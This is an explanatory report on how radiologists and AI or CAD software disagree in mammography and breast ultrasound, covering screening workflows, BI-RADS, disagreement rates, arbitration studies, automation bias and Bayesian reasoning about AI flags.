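# When radiologists and AI disagree in mammography and breast ultrasound

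## How breast images are read and where software enters

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, usually every one to three years, to find cancers while they are small. In a typical European programme, about one woman in 200 has a cancer to find. Clinicians look for these cancers in images where normal tissue can hide a tumour or look like one. Software now analyses the same images, and its result often differs from the clinician's. How the clinician responds to the disagreement can determine whether a cancer is missed or a healthy woman is called back for unnecessary tests.

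The *reader* is the clinician who interprets the images. Most readers are radiologists, though in the UK some are breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers (the professionals who take the images).

### Two readers and a discussion

At the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, women aged 40 to 74 get an invitation to screening every two years. A radiographer takes two images of each breast, one from above (the craniocaudal view) and one at a slant from the side (the mediolateral oblique view). According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), two radiologists then each read the examination, knowing the woman's biopsy history and any symptom she mentioned, and each decides whether to flag it as abnormal. If either does, it goes to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists decide together whether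 to recall the woman for further tests or send her a "healthy letter".

England works in much the same way, with more local variation. NHS Breast Screening Programme guidance, updated in September 2024, requires double reading but lets each service choose whether a panel or a third reader arbitrates. Some services arbitrate only when the two readers disagree. Others also review women whom both readers flagged, to lower a high recall rate. Such arbitration can spare women an unnecessary recall, but it cannot catch a cancer that both readers missed, because services don't send that examination to the arbitrator.

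The second reader may know what the first one decided. The English reporting system offers "blind" second reading as an option, but the accompanying paperwork can still reveal the first result. The concern that one reader's opinion will influence the next therefore predates AI.

### One reader and the BI-RADS scale

Double reading is the European norm, and the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest it over single reading. The United States is the main exception, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. There, one radiologist normally reads the same four images and decides alone. American readers also recall more women, about 10 to 12% per screening round, while organised European programmes generally aim for 3 to 7%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in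 breast screening*.

The American reader records the decision on BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology (ACR). The ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) ties each category to a next step and to a likelihood of cancer:

| Category | Meaning | Next step | Likelihood of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | More imaging, or comparison with earlier images | None assigned |
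| 1 | Negative | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 2 | Benign | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 3 | Probably benign | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance | Up to 2% |
| 4 | Suspicious | Tissue diagnosis, usually a biopsy | Above 2%, below 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Tissue diagnosis | 95% or more |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Treatment | None assigned |

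Category 4 covers such a wide range that the ACR splits it into 4A (up to a 10% chance of cancer), 4B (up to 50%) and 4C. On a screening mammogram, the radiologist usually chooses between 1 or 2, which sends the woman back to routine screening, and 0, which recalls her. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), in *BI-RADS v2025*, stress that a finding that already looks suspicious should get a 4 or 5 without delay, rather than a 0. The Swedish readers in Al-Bazzaz's study used a five-point scale "similar to" BI-RADS, so a 3 in a European paper may not have the American meaning.

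### Counting right and wrong decisions

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports counts from ordinary double reading. Of 22,673 screening examinations, 6.3% (about 1,430) went to a consensus discussion because at least one radiologist had noticed something. After these discussions, the radiologists recalled 3.1% of all the women (about 700), of whom 115 had cancer. Another 15 women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a negative screen. These were *interval cancers*, which are found after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

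*Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening finds, here 115 of 130, or 88%. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer who are not recalled. About 580 of the roughly 22,540 women without cancer were recalled, so specificity is 97%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here about 16%, or one in six.

These sums depend on choices about what to count. Five of the 15 women with interval cancers had been recalled, but further tests missed the disease. Judged on the reading of the mammograms alone, sensitivity would be 120 out of 130, or 92%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues count cancers diagnosed within two years of the screen. A longer follow-up includes more interval cancers, which lowers sensitivity even if the readers perform no differently. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, because some tumours grow between screens. *Interval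 cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)* attributes the rate to how the disease develops, how often women attend, and how sensitive the test is.

A reader who recalls women more readily will find more cancers but also alarm more healthy women. The balance between the two is called the reader's or program's *operating point*. Because so few women have cancer, a small change in specificity affects many people. In the example, losing one percentage point of specificity would mean about 225 more needless recalls, while losing ten points of sensitivity would mean 13 more missed cancers.

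The rarity of cancer in screening also makes laboratory results hard to apply to a clinic. Researchers often use an *enriched test set*, which has a much higher proportion of cancers than real screening, because otherwise their readers would have to look at thousands of normal images to see a handful of tumours. If readers had the same sensitivity and specificity as in the example, but half the women in the set had cancer, their positive predictive value would rise from 16% to 97%.

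### How ultrasound differs

Ultrasound usually follows mammography and serves a different purpose. Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018) describe the usual American sequence in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance*. The radiologist studies the mammogram and decides whether ultrasound is needed. If it is, a technologist scans the breast and saves images, and the radiologist interprets them, sometimes after scanning the patient in person to check.

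Ultrasound readings depend a good deal on who holds the probe, because neither the reader nor the software can take account of a lesion's ragged edge if the operator never saved a view of it. Someone has usually found a lump or a shadow already, so the reader's task is to judge what it is, and often whether to biopsy it. The ACR's *Ultrasound Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) sets the threshold for biopsy where the mammography form does, between category 3, which calls for follow-up at six months, and category 4, which calls for a tissue diagnosis. Barinov and colleagues regard the choice between 3 and 4A as the decision with the greatest clinical consequences. An error there can delay a cancer diagnosis by half a year or lead to a needle biopsy of a harmless lump.

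Some services, however, use ultrasound as an extra screening test, particularly for women with dense breasts, with either a hand-held probe or a machine that sweeps the whole breast. In that setting, finding any lesions is again part of the job.

### What the software produces

The first generation of mammography software, computer-aided detection (*CAD*), marked areas that might deserve a second look, but its benefit in everyday practice later came into doubt. In this report, *AI* means the software that succeeded CAD, which uses deep learning to learn patterns from large numbers of example images. AI still places marks, called *prompts*, but it also scores them and usually grades the whole examination.

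Insight MMG, the product that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used, gives each suspicious area an abnormality score between 0 and 100, and the highest score in any of the four images becomes the score for the examination. In their set-up, the software showed a coloured prompt on the image for scores of 10 or more but flagged the examination only at 40 or more, a threshold chosen to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist. A reader could therefore see a prompt on an examination that the software classed as negative. Whether software and reader "disagree" about such a case depends on which output one looks at and where the threshold was set. Products also use different scales. Transpara, a rival program, grades examinations from 1 to 10.

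Ultrasound software mostly grades lesions that a person has already selected. In the system that Barinov and colleagues studied, a radiologist outlined the lesion in two perpendicular views, and the program returned a score from 0 to 1, divided into four equal bands labelled benign, probably benign, suspicious and malignant. The score is not a probability of cancer, although the labels resemble those used in BI-RADS. A score of 0.3 is labelled "probably benign", but a lesion with a 30% chance of being cancer would clearly warrant biopsy under BI-RADS.

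### The roles software can take

The same program can be used at different points in the pathway. A *concurrent* aid shows its output together with the images. A *sequential* aid shows its output only after the reader has recorded an opinion, which the reader may then revise. The terminology is confusing because Barinov and colleagues, like some other ultrasound researchers, call concurrent use "independent" reading.

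In mammography, an *independent reader* is software that replaces one of the usual two human readers or joins them. Its flags go to consensus discussion, much as a human reader's would. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, also found a variant in which a flag from either the software or the single radiologist leads to recall without discussion. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* describes another version, in which a second human reads only the examinations on which the software and the first reader disagree.

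As a *triage tool*, software sorts examinations before anyone reads them, and its score is used to decide how many people read each one, sometimes none. As a *safety net*, it is used after the readers have made their decision. The GEMINI study, published as *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used it this way in a UK service. Two readers, and a third if they disagreed, reached a decision without seeing the AI output. If they decided against recall but the software had flagged the examination, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions marked on the images.

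The form a disagreement takes depends on which of these roles the software has. With a concurrent or sequential aid, one person weighs the output against what he or she can see and may *override* it, meaning decide against it. With software as an independent reader or a safety net, the disagreement appears as an *AI-only flag*, an examination that the software flagged and no human reader did, and other people have to judge it. When triage removes low-scoring examinations altogether, no one reads them, so a cancer among them is missed without any disagreement.

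Official advice leaves radiologists in charge. The European Commission guidelines, as they stood in July 2026, suggest using AI to support double reading and advise against replacing double reading with a single reader plus AI. Both recommendations rest on evidence of very low certainty. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging in *ESR Essentials*, treat AI as an optional aid that radiologists may overrule without explaining why in the report.

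### Four kinds of disagreement

Apart from differences in finer grading, a reader and the software can disagree about an examination in two ways: only the software flags it, or only the reader would. In either case, the software may be right or wrong, and the reader can follow or override it.

| Disagreement | Truth | Reader follows the software | Reader overrides the software |
|---|---|---|---|
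| Software flags, reader would not | Cancer (software right) | Cancer found | Mistaken override: cancer missed |
| Software flags, reader would not | No cancer (software wrong) | Commission error: needless recall | Justified override: recall avoided |
| Reader would flag, software does not | Cancer (software wrong) | Omission error: cancer missed | Justified override: cancer found |
| Reader would flag, software does not | No cancer (software right) | Recall avoided | Mistaken override: needless recall |

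In ultrasound, "biopsy" takes the place of "recall".

An *omission error* is missing a finding because the software did not flag it, and a *commission error* is acting on a wrong positive suggestion. Missed cancers and unnecessary recalls each appear twice in the table because either can result from following the software or from overriding it. A count of missed cancers alone therefore cannot show whether readers trusted the software too much or too little.

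Calling a reader "mistaken" here means judging the decision by its outcome, which is a harsh standard. In the worked example, five in six recalls found no cancer even though the service was working properly. A reader who recalls a woman against the software's advice will usually turn out to be "mistaken" in this sense, but may still have been right to recall her given what the images showed.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own evidence, is one explanation for the errors in the third column. Conti (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, gives the example of a radiologist in a busy session who sees no AI marks on a mammogram, signs it off as negative and misses a small tumour with spiky edges. Another explanation is that a reader who is unsure, and who knows the program is good, may reasonably follow it and still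 be wrong.

*Anchoring* means keeping a judgment too close to an opinion one already holds or has just seen, and it can affect how radiologists use software in two nearly opposite ways. In one of Conti's examples, a radiologist remembers a patient's harmless cyst and dismisses a changed lesion in the same spot. Anchoring on one's own opinion like this makes a reader resist the software, even when it is right. In another example, a radiologist sees a low AI score and drops a well-founded suspicion. Anchoring on the software's output makes a reader follow it, even when it is wrong. Conti also describes *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen a program make a mistake distrust it from then on, even if it is more accurate than they are. This would tend to produce mistaken overrides.

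Omission errors are the hardest of these to catch in ordinary practice. A system can log when a reader overrides a prompt. But if a reader misses something after searching less carefully because the screen shows no prompts, the reader and the software record the same negative result and appear to have agreed.

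## How often readers and software disagree, and what a disagreement is worth as evidence

Once a reader has seen the software's output, the record may no longer show what the reader would have decided alone. Retrospective comparisons avoid this problem. Researchers run a program on mammograms that readers judged years ago without AI, then compare its results with the readers' decisions. This shows every disagreement, because no reader could change a decision in response to the software. It also means that nobody knows how the disagreements would have been resolved, and much of this research is an attempt to guess that.

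### Disagreement rates

*Can AI be a second reader in breast cancer screening?* (Ridley, 2020) reports a comparison on 40,588 screening mammograms, which Nisha Sharma of Leeds Teaching Hospitals presented at the 2020 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The two human readers had disagreed on 3% of the mammograms, while the first reader and an AI program disagreed on 18%. *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell, 2024) examined 108,970 consecutive screens from Western Australia and found 20,120 (18.5%) on which the radiologist and AI differed and no arbitrator had ruled.

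In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) ran the commercial program Mia on 275,900 examinations from seven sites in the UK and Hungary. Replacing the second reader with Mia would have raised the share of examinations needing arbitration from 3.3% to 12.3%. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) made the same substitution with a Google system for 45,602 women at two London centres, and the rises in arbitration were smaller.

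| Comparison | Two human readers | One reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ridley | 3.0% | 18.1% |
| Marinovich and colleagues | – | at least 18.5% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 3.3% | 12.3% |
| Warren and colleagues, centre 1 | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Warren and colleagues, centre 2 | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The second London centre sends every case that either reader flags to arbitration, including cases that both flag. Its figures are therefore arbitration rates rather than rates of disagreement alone, and its arbitration load was already heavy before AI was involved.

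The low figures for human readers may understate how often they would disagree if they read independently. At the sites in the 2023 study, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, and some presumably did. The AI could not, which may explain part of the rise in disagreement from 3% to 12%.

That probably isn't the whole explanation. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) showed second readers the first reader's marks in every case, whether the first reader was a radiologist or AI. The second readers agreed with a radiologist 93% of the time and with the AI 80% of the time. But the AI also raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, and false alarms matter a great deal.

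### The threshold sets the rate

Nearly all screened women are healthy, so the disagreement rate depends mostly on how often the reader and the AI each flag healthy women. Suppose a reader flags 4% of healthy women, the AI flags 6%, and their false alarms are unrelated. They will disagree about 9.5% of healthy women. If the AI flags 13%, they will disagree about 16%. In the study that Sharma presented in 2020, the AI's specificity was 87.2%, so it flagged about one healthy woman in eight, which accounts for most of the 18% disagreement rate.

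Hannah Milch and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) showed how much results depend on the choice of threshold, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025). They ran a commercial program on more than 30,000 American screening examinations, most of them ordinary digital mammograms. The program sorts examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk. On the digital mammograms, the radiologists had recalled 7.2% of women and found 88.6% of the cancers.

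If only "elevated" counted as a flag, the AI flagged 14.0% of women and caught 74.4% of the cancers. If "intermediate" counted too, it flagged 41.8% of women and caught 94.0% of the cancers. Radiologists recalled 7.2% of women, so the women flagged only by the AI must make up at least 6.8% of all women at the stricter setting and 34.6% at the looser one. This minimum changes only because the threshold does, since the images, the program and the radiologists are the same.

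In one of the UCLA examples, the radiologist rated the examination BI-RADS 1 (negative), while the AI marked an asymmetry on the outer side of the breast in one view and rated the examination intermediate risk. No cancer appeared within a year, so the AI's result counted as a correct negative at the stricter setting and a false alarm at the looser one.

A threshold can also become outdated. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial installation of Google's system at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, where no one acted on its output. The researchers had set the thresholds using images from around 2016. In the first weeks, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the thresholds were reset, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The researchers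 attributed the drift to several changes, including newer X-ray machines and readers who had begun recalling fewer women. A disagreement rate therefore applies to one program at one setting in one service, and a buyer should not expect the same rate elsewhere.

### Guessing what the arbitrators would have decided

A disagreement affects a woman's care only once someone resolves it. In the old records, nobody had resolved most of the AI-only flags, because both human readers had judged the woman healthy and no arbitrator saw her images. Researchers have used different methods to supply the missing decisions, and their results depend on the method.

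Sharma and colleagues used the historical arbitration decision where there was one. Where there was none, they used the second reader's original opinion, which in such cases matched the first reader's. In effect, their rule discarded every AI-only flag on a woman whom both readers had passed. The AI had flagged 111 cancers that later surfaced as interval cancers, but the rule kept only 27 of those flags. It kept 37 of the AI's 177 flags on cancers that readers found at the next screening round. The researchers regarded their detection figures as a lower bound, reasoning that real arbitrators who saw the AI's opinion might catch more of these cancers.

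The Google team's main study, which covered 115,973 women at five UK services, took nearly the opposite approach. It counted cancers before arbitration, which assumes that arbitrators would never dismiss one. By that count, a reader paired with AI detected 231 cancers that two human readers missed, but missed 40 that they detected. Detection rose by about 18%, and arbitration reads rose by 60%.

Marinovich and colleagues treated the arbitrators' skill as unknown, so they simulated arbitration for the 20,120 unsettled disagreements in their study. They assigned each disagreement a random probability of recall, repeated this 1,000 times, and varied how well the simulated arbitrators told cancers from healthy breasts. Perfect arbitrators would have raised detection from 6.97 to 7.30 cancers per 1,000 screens, a net gain of about 36 cancers from the 20,120 disagreements.

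Imperfect arbitrators could easily lose the gain. To be 95% sure of beating the existing programme, they had to recognise at least 63% of the interval cancers in the pile, assuming they caught every cancer the programme had found. If they caught only 80% of those, they had to recognise at least 91% of the interval cancers. They also could not recall more than 6.5% of the healthy women in the pile without pushing the whole programme's recall rate above its existing 3.38%.

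Warren and colleagues had 22 NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 examinations under their centres' usual rules. For women in the AI arm, the readers could see the AI's boxes on the images and the first reader's opinion on paper. The women had up to 39 months of follow-up, so the researchers knew which of them later turned out to have cancer.

Before arbitration, a reader paired with AI flagged 32.4% of the future interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The share of cancers found at the next screening round that were flagged with AI also fell, from 34.0% to 8.1%. Arbitration removed almost all of the advantage counted in the Google team's main study. The final overall detection rates were nearly the same, at 7.8 per 1,000 with AI and 7.6 without.

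The AI had flagged 27% of the 136 interval cancers, or about 37, and the arbitrators overruled 28 of these, so they upheld roughly a quarter of its early finds. In the 2023 simulation, which used a crude rule that dismissed nearly everything, 27 of 111 were upheld, also about a quarter. The supposed lower bound was therefore close to what real arbitrators did, at least in this setting, and far below the 63% that the Australian simulation required.

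The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, but that does not make them careless, since they also correctly overruled it on 2,307 women without cancer. Some of the 93 flags were right only by luck. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of the 84 the AI had marked only the wrong places. An arbitrator who inspects the marked spot, sees nothing there and rejects the flag has judged the evidence properly. Another 44 cases look much more like real missed chances, because the AI had marked the cancer, though in 20 of them it had also marked other areas.

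Three-quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could compare with the current ones but the AI did not analyse. A lesion that hasn't changed in three years is reassuring, although some such lesions are cancer.

The readers also knew that their answers would not affect any woman's care, which may have changed how cautious they were. But a Swedish trial suggests the same conclusion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the trial's investigators suspected consensus panels recall too few of the women whom only the software flags.

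### Which cases divide them

In women without cancer, radiologists and AI mostly make false-positive calls on different examinations. This matters because a second opinion from AI would add little if both made the same mistakes. *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI* (Hall, 2025) describes a comparison by Tara Shahrvini and colleagues at UCLA on 3,183 examinations with digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT), a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices. Radiologists and AI each had a false-positive rate of 10%, but only 13% of the false-positive examinations were common to both.

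Even that overstates the agreement, because the radiologist and the AI agreed on at least one finding in only 46 of the 71 examinations that both wrongly flagged. In the other 25, they flagged different findings.

Radiologists and the AI also tended to raise different kinds of false alarm. Benign calcifications (specks of calcium) made up 40% of the findings on examinations that only the AI flagged, whereas the most common false alarm among radiologists was a mass, at 47%. Of the women wrongly flagged only by radiologists, 57% had dense breasts, compared with 24% of those wrongly flagged only by the AI. The AI marked 932 findings on the examinations that only it flagged, while radiologists marked 315 on those that only they flagged.

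Still, the overlap was larger than chance would produce. Two readers who each had a false-positive rate of 10% and erred independently would both flag about 32 of 3,183 examinations, but the actual number was 71. The shared false alarms also seem to have been more serious than the rest. Among the cases where both agreed on the finding, 39% went to biopsy, and 44% of those biopsies found high-risk lesions, meaning abnormal tissue that isn't cancer but raises concern about it.

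Cancers on which readers and AI disagree are harder to study because there are so few. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) began with 1,829 examinations from earlier European reader studies and ended up with 26 usable cancers. The AI had missed 15, and at least one human reader had missed the other 11. They then asked 14 radiologists to describe each of the 26.

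The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for those that people missed. The radiologists more often saw no lesion at all in the AI's misses (29% of ratings, against 16%). The cancers that people missed tended to look worse in hindsight and more often contained calcifications of a malignant type, though most of these differences could be due to chance. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people often overlooked a visible lesion, whereas the AI more often detected something but scored it below the threshold.

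Ten of the 11 human misses came from a single hospital's dataset, and the 14 radiologists agreed poorly with one another, so this is only a hint. The French experiment by Sossavi and colleagues offers a little support: the eight cancers the AI missed averaged 10 mm, while the 15 that at least one radiologist missed averaged 16 mm.

### What a disagreement is worth: an illustration

The numbers in this example are made up but realistic. Of 10,000 women screened, 60 have cancer. The reader and the AI both have a sensitivity of 75%, but the reader's specificity is 96% and the AI's is 94%. We assume for now that their errors are independent given cancer status. This means the AI is equally likely to miss a cancer whether or not the reader missed it, and equally likely to flag a healthy woman whether or not the reader flagged her.

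The AI-only row counts the women whom the AI flags and the reader passes. The reader misses 15 of the 60 cancers, and the AI flags 75% of those, or about 11. The reader correctly passes 9,542 of the 9,940 healthy women, and the AI flags 6% of those, or about 573. The other rows work the same way.

| Who flags the examination | With cancer | Without cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 34 | 24 | 59% |
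| Reader only | 11 | 374 | 2.9% |
| AI only | 11 | 573 | 1.9% |
| Neither | 4 | 8,970 | 0.04% |

When the reader and the software both flag an examination, cancer is more likely than not, and when neither does, about one woman in 2,400 has cancer. When only one flags it, the probability of cancer is 2 or 3%. That is several times the 0.6% risk before the examination is read, but far below the proportion of ordinary recalls that find cancer.

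An arbitrator who rejected all 584 AI-only flags without looking would be right 98% of the time but miss all 11 cancers. Accepting every flag would catch those cancers but also recall 573 healthy women. We should therefore expect competent arbitrators to overrule the AI often, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they can pick out the 11 cancers. A yes-or-no flag also omits useful information, because a score far above the threshold is stronger evidence of cancer than one just over it. Some proposed workflows use the AI's confidence to route examinations.

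If a single reader notices a faint asymmetry and puts the chance of cancer at 4%, but the AI flags nothing, how much should the reader lower that estimate?

Imagine 1,000 women with a finding like this one. Forty have cancer, and the AI is silent on a quarter of them, which is 10. The other 960 don't, and the AI is silent on 94% of them, which is about 902. So the AI is silent on 912 women, and 10 of these have cancer, or 1.1%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In its shorter form, one multiplies the odds of cancer by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often the AI is silent when there is cancer divided by how often it is silent when there isn't:

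odds after = odds before × (0.25 / 0.94) = (4 / 96) × 0.27 ≈ 0.011

If the AI had flagged the finding, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.75 / 0.06, or 12.5, and the suspicion would have risen from 4% to 34%.

Some deference to the AI is therefore rational. A fall in the probability of cancer from 4% to 1.1% even crosses the 2% threshold above which BI-RADS recommends biopsy instead of follow-up. A reader who dismisses the finding after seeing that the AI did not flag it will miss a cancer about once in 90 times. Each miss will count as an omission error even though the reader's reasoning was sound.

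This reasoning holds, though, only if the 4% is the reader's own estimate from the images and the AI is as sensitive as the reader believes. If the missing prompt has already lowered the estimate, adjusting for it again counts the same evidence twice. If an experimenter has filled a test set with cancers that the software missed, the lack of a prompt gives no reassurance, and a reader who relies on the advertised accuracy will perform poorly on that set despite reasoning correctly.

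### When both find the same cancers difficult

The assumption of independence simplified the calculation, but it is false for cancers. In the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, the AI flagged 88.2% of the 2,310 cancers found at screening but only 29.8% of the 373 interval cancers, which the readers had let through. If the AI's misses were unrelated to the readers' misses, it would have flagged roughly 80% of each group.

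Some of those interval cancers were probably not visible on the day of screening. They are even harder to detect than faint lesions, but in both cases neither the reader nor the AI flags anything, and the lack of a flag is weak evidence that no cancer is present. The first human reader had flagged only 7% of the interval cancers, which makes the AI look very good by comparison. But the comparison is biased against the human readers, because a cancer enters that group only if they cleared the exam.

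Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, found a smaller drop in AI performance on cancers that were harder for readers. They adapted two publicly available research models to Australian images. The better one detected 83% of the cancers that, according to a review panel, two readers had missed at an earlier screen, compared with 90% of the rest. It also did slightly worse when two radiologists outlining the same cancer disagreed about where it was. Jiang and colleagues are hopeful that AI could catch more than 80% of the cancers that double reading misses, but that figure looks optimistic given the London results. Their collection also had no known interval cancers, and no arbitrator decided whether the AI's flags should lead to recall.

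Engineers had described the general problem long before. At City University in London, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed a reader with CAD as they would a machine with two safety components. A second component can help in two ways. It gives another chance to catch a random slip, which is redundancy. It may also be good at the very cases on which the first is weak, which is *diversity*. How much diversity there is shows up in one term of their formula for the chance that reader and software both fail to notice a cancer:

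P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the cancers that are hard for the reader are also hard for the software. If it is zero, the two fail independently, and multiplying their miss rates gives the share of cancers that both miss. If it is positive, both miss the same cancer more often than that product suggests. A negative covariance would be ideal, and a designer might accept a weaker program to get it.

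In the illustration, suppose that 45 of the 60 cancers are plain and 15 are subtle, and that the reader and the AI each find 90% of the plain ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Each still has a sensitivity of 75%, so testing either one alone would not show that they tend to miss the same cancers. About 8 cancers are missed by both, nearly all of them subtle, compared with about 4 if their misses were independent. The covariance between their misses is 0.0675, which raises the chance of a joint miss from 6.25% to 13%. The AI-only flags contain about 7 cancers instead of 11, and the share with cancer falls from 1.9% to 1.2%.

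The absence of an AI flag is also weaker evidence against a subtle cancer than against a plain one. Suppose again that the reader's suspicion is 4%, and that the AI still flags 6% of healthy women whatever the finding looks like. If the cancer would be a plain one, which the AI misses 10% of the time, the absence of a flag lowers the suspicion to 0.4%. If it would be a subtle one, which the AI misses 70% of the time, the suspicion falls only to 3.0%.

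The earlier answer of 1.1% was an average that fits neither case. It is also too low for the reader who most wants help, which is the more dangerous error. An experienced reader looking at an obvious cancer would seldom estimate its probability at only 4%, so a suspicion that weak is likely to concern something subtle, and the AI's failure to flag a subtle finding is very weak evidence against cancer. A reader who has learned from hundreds of ordinary examinations that the AI is usually right will tend to give that evidence too much weight.

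Strigini and colleagues went on to a second model, because they doubted that readers using CAD really search the images first and look at the prompts afterwards. This model allows the software to affect the reader in any way at all. For each class of cancer, it asks how often the reader misses the cancer when the software has marked it, and how often when the software has not. They illustrated it with invented figures that they considered to be of a realistic order:

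| Class of cancer | Share of cancers | Software misses | Reader misses if software marked it | Reader misses if software did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

With these figures, the reader using the software misses 18.9% of all cancers. Suppose the manufacturer can cut the software's misses by 90% in one of the two classes. Doing so for the easy cancers, which are nine times as common, would lower the reader's miss rate only to 18.7%. Doing so for the difficult ones would lower it to 17.1%. The benefit depends on the gap between the last two columns, which the engineers call the importance index. It is 4 percentage points for easy cancers and 50 for difficult ones. Average accuracy, which a manufacturer is most likely to advertise, is therefore a poor guide to which program would help a reader more.

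In the model, the reader misses 40% of difficult cancers even when the software marks them correctly. Marking more of these cancers therefore cannot reduce misses below 40% unless the software also changes how the reader responds to prompts. Similarly, the London arbitrators dismissed cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

A large gap between the two columns does not prove that the reader missed cancers because the software did not mark them. Some "difficult" cancers are harder than others, and the reader and the software might both fail on the hardest ones even if the reader never looked at the prompts. That would produce the same gap, so Strigini and colleagues thought "coherence index" might be the safer name. To tell influence from shared difficulty, researchers have to show readers the same cancers with and without the software's output, as they did in experiments with CAD.

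## Experiments with earlier detection software that missed cancers

One of the largest of these experiments took place at five English screening centres in 2001 and 2002. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, tested the R2 ImageChecker, then the leading CAD product, on film mammograms from 180 women. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had found 40 of the cancers, and readers had missed the other 20, which were diagnosed later as interval cancers. Fifty readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) judged every case with and without CAD, at least a week apart. They consulted the CAD prompts on a paper printout beside the films.

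On average, CAD made no measurable difference. Readers recalled roughly three in four of the cancers with or without it, and their specificity hardly changed. Taylor and colleagues then tested a second set of cases that favoured CAD. Each of its 44 cancers had previously been missed by a film reader, and the researchers preferred cancers that CAD had marked. Even so, sensitivity rose only from 78% to 81% with CAD, just short of statistical significance.

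The City University group behind the reliability model obtained the raw data from the 180-case trial and concluded that the explanation was something other than readers ignoring the prompts. Readers did have reason to ignore them, because in one evaluation the program placed an average of two prompts on each case, and most women screened don't have cancer.

### An average of zero made from two effects

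CAD of this generation was meant to help readers search for lesions. Hartswood and Procter (2000), in *Computer-Aided Mammography*, describe three ways a reader can miss a lesion: never looking at it, looking at it too briefly, or looking long enough but misjudging it. Prompts were meant to help only with the first two. Designers did not intend readers to treat a prompt, or its absence, as clinically meaningful.

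The City group looked for cases on which the same reader had decided differently in the two sessions. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports that about 28% of decisions changed. That figure probably includes every move on the trial's four-point scale, which ran from "recall" through two "discuss" options to "no recall". Counts in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) show that about 17% of decisions switched between right and wrong.

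It would be a mistake to credit or blame CAD for all of these changes. Readers are inconsistent. If a radiologist would recall a certain faint cancer half the time, two readings of it will disagree half the time, with or without software. But inconsistency of this kind should produce about as many changes for the better as for the worse, and the balance should not depend on whether CAD was right. In the trial it did depend on that:

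| Cases | Right only with CAD | Right only without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that CAD marked | 147 | 113 |
| Cancers that CAD missed | 73 | 89 |
| Healthy women, no prompts | 103 | 42 |
| Healthy women, false prompts | 443 | 495 |

Most of the changes cancel out and are presumably noise. For the cancers, there was a net gain of 34 correct decisions where CAD had marked the cancer and a net loss of 16 where it had missed it. The overall gain was only 18 correct decisions out of almost 3,000, which is why the trial did not detect an overall effect.

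The evidence that these two effects are real is modest for cancers. The test on the counts above gives a p-value of 0.027, but it treats every decision as independent, even though the same 50 readers and 60 cancers recur throughout. A case-by-case comparison gives 0.045. The result for healthy women is much firmer. When CAD placed no prompts on a healthy woman's mammogram, readers' false recalls fell from 15.5% to 9.7%. The absence of prompts correctly reassured readers about these women, and this was the clearest effect of CAD in the trial, although its designers had not planned it.

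Readers also made poor use of correct prompts. Without CAD, they missed cancers 741 times, and 314 of those misses were of cancers that CAD would have marked. With CAD, they still missed marked cancers 279 times. Sensitivity would have risen by about 10 percentage points if they had recalled every marked cancer without missing more of the unmarked ones.

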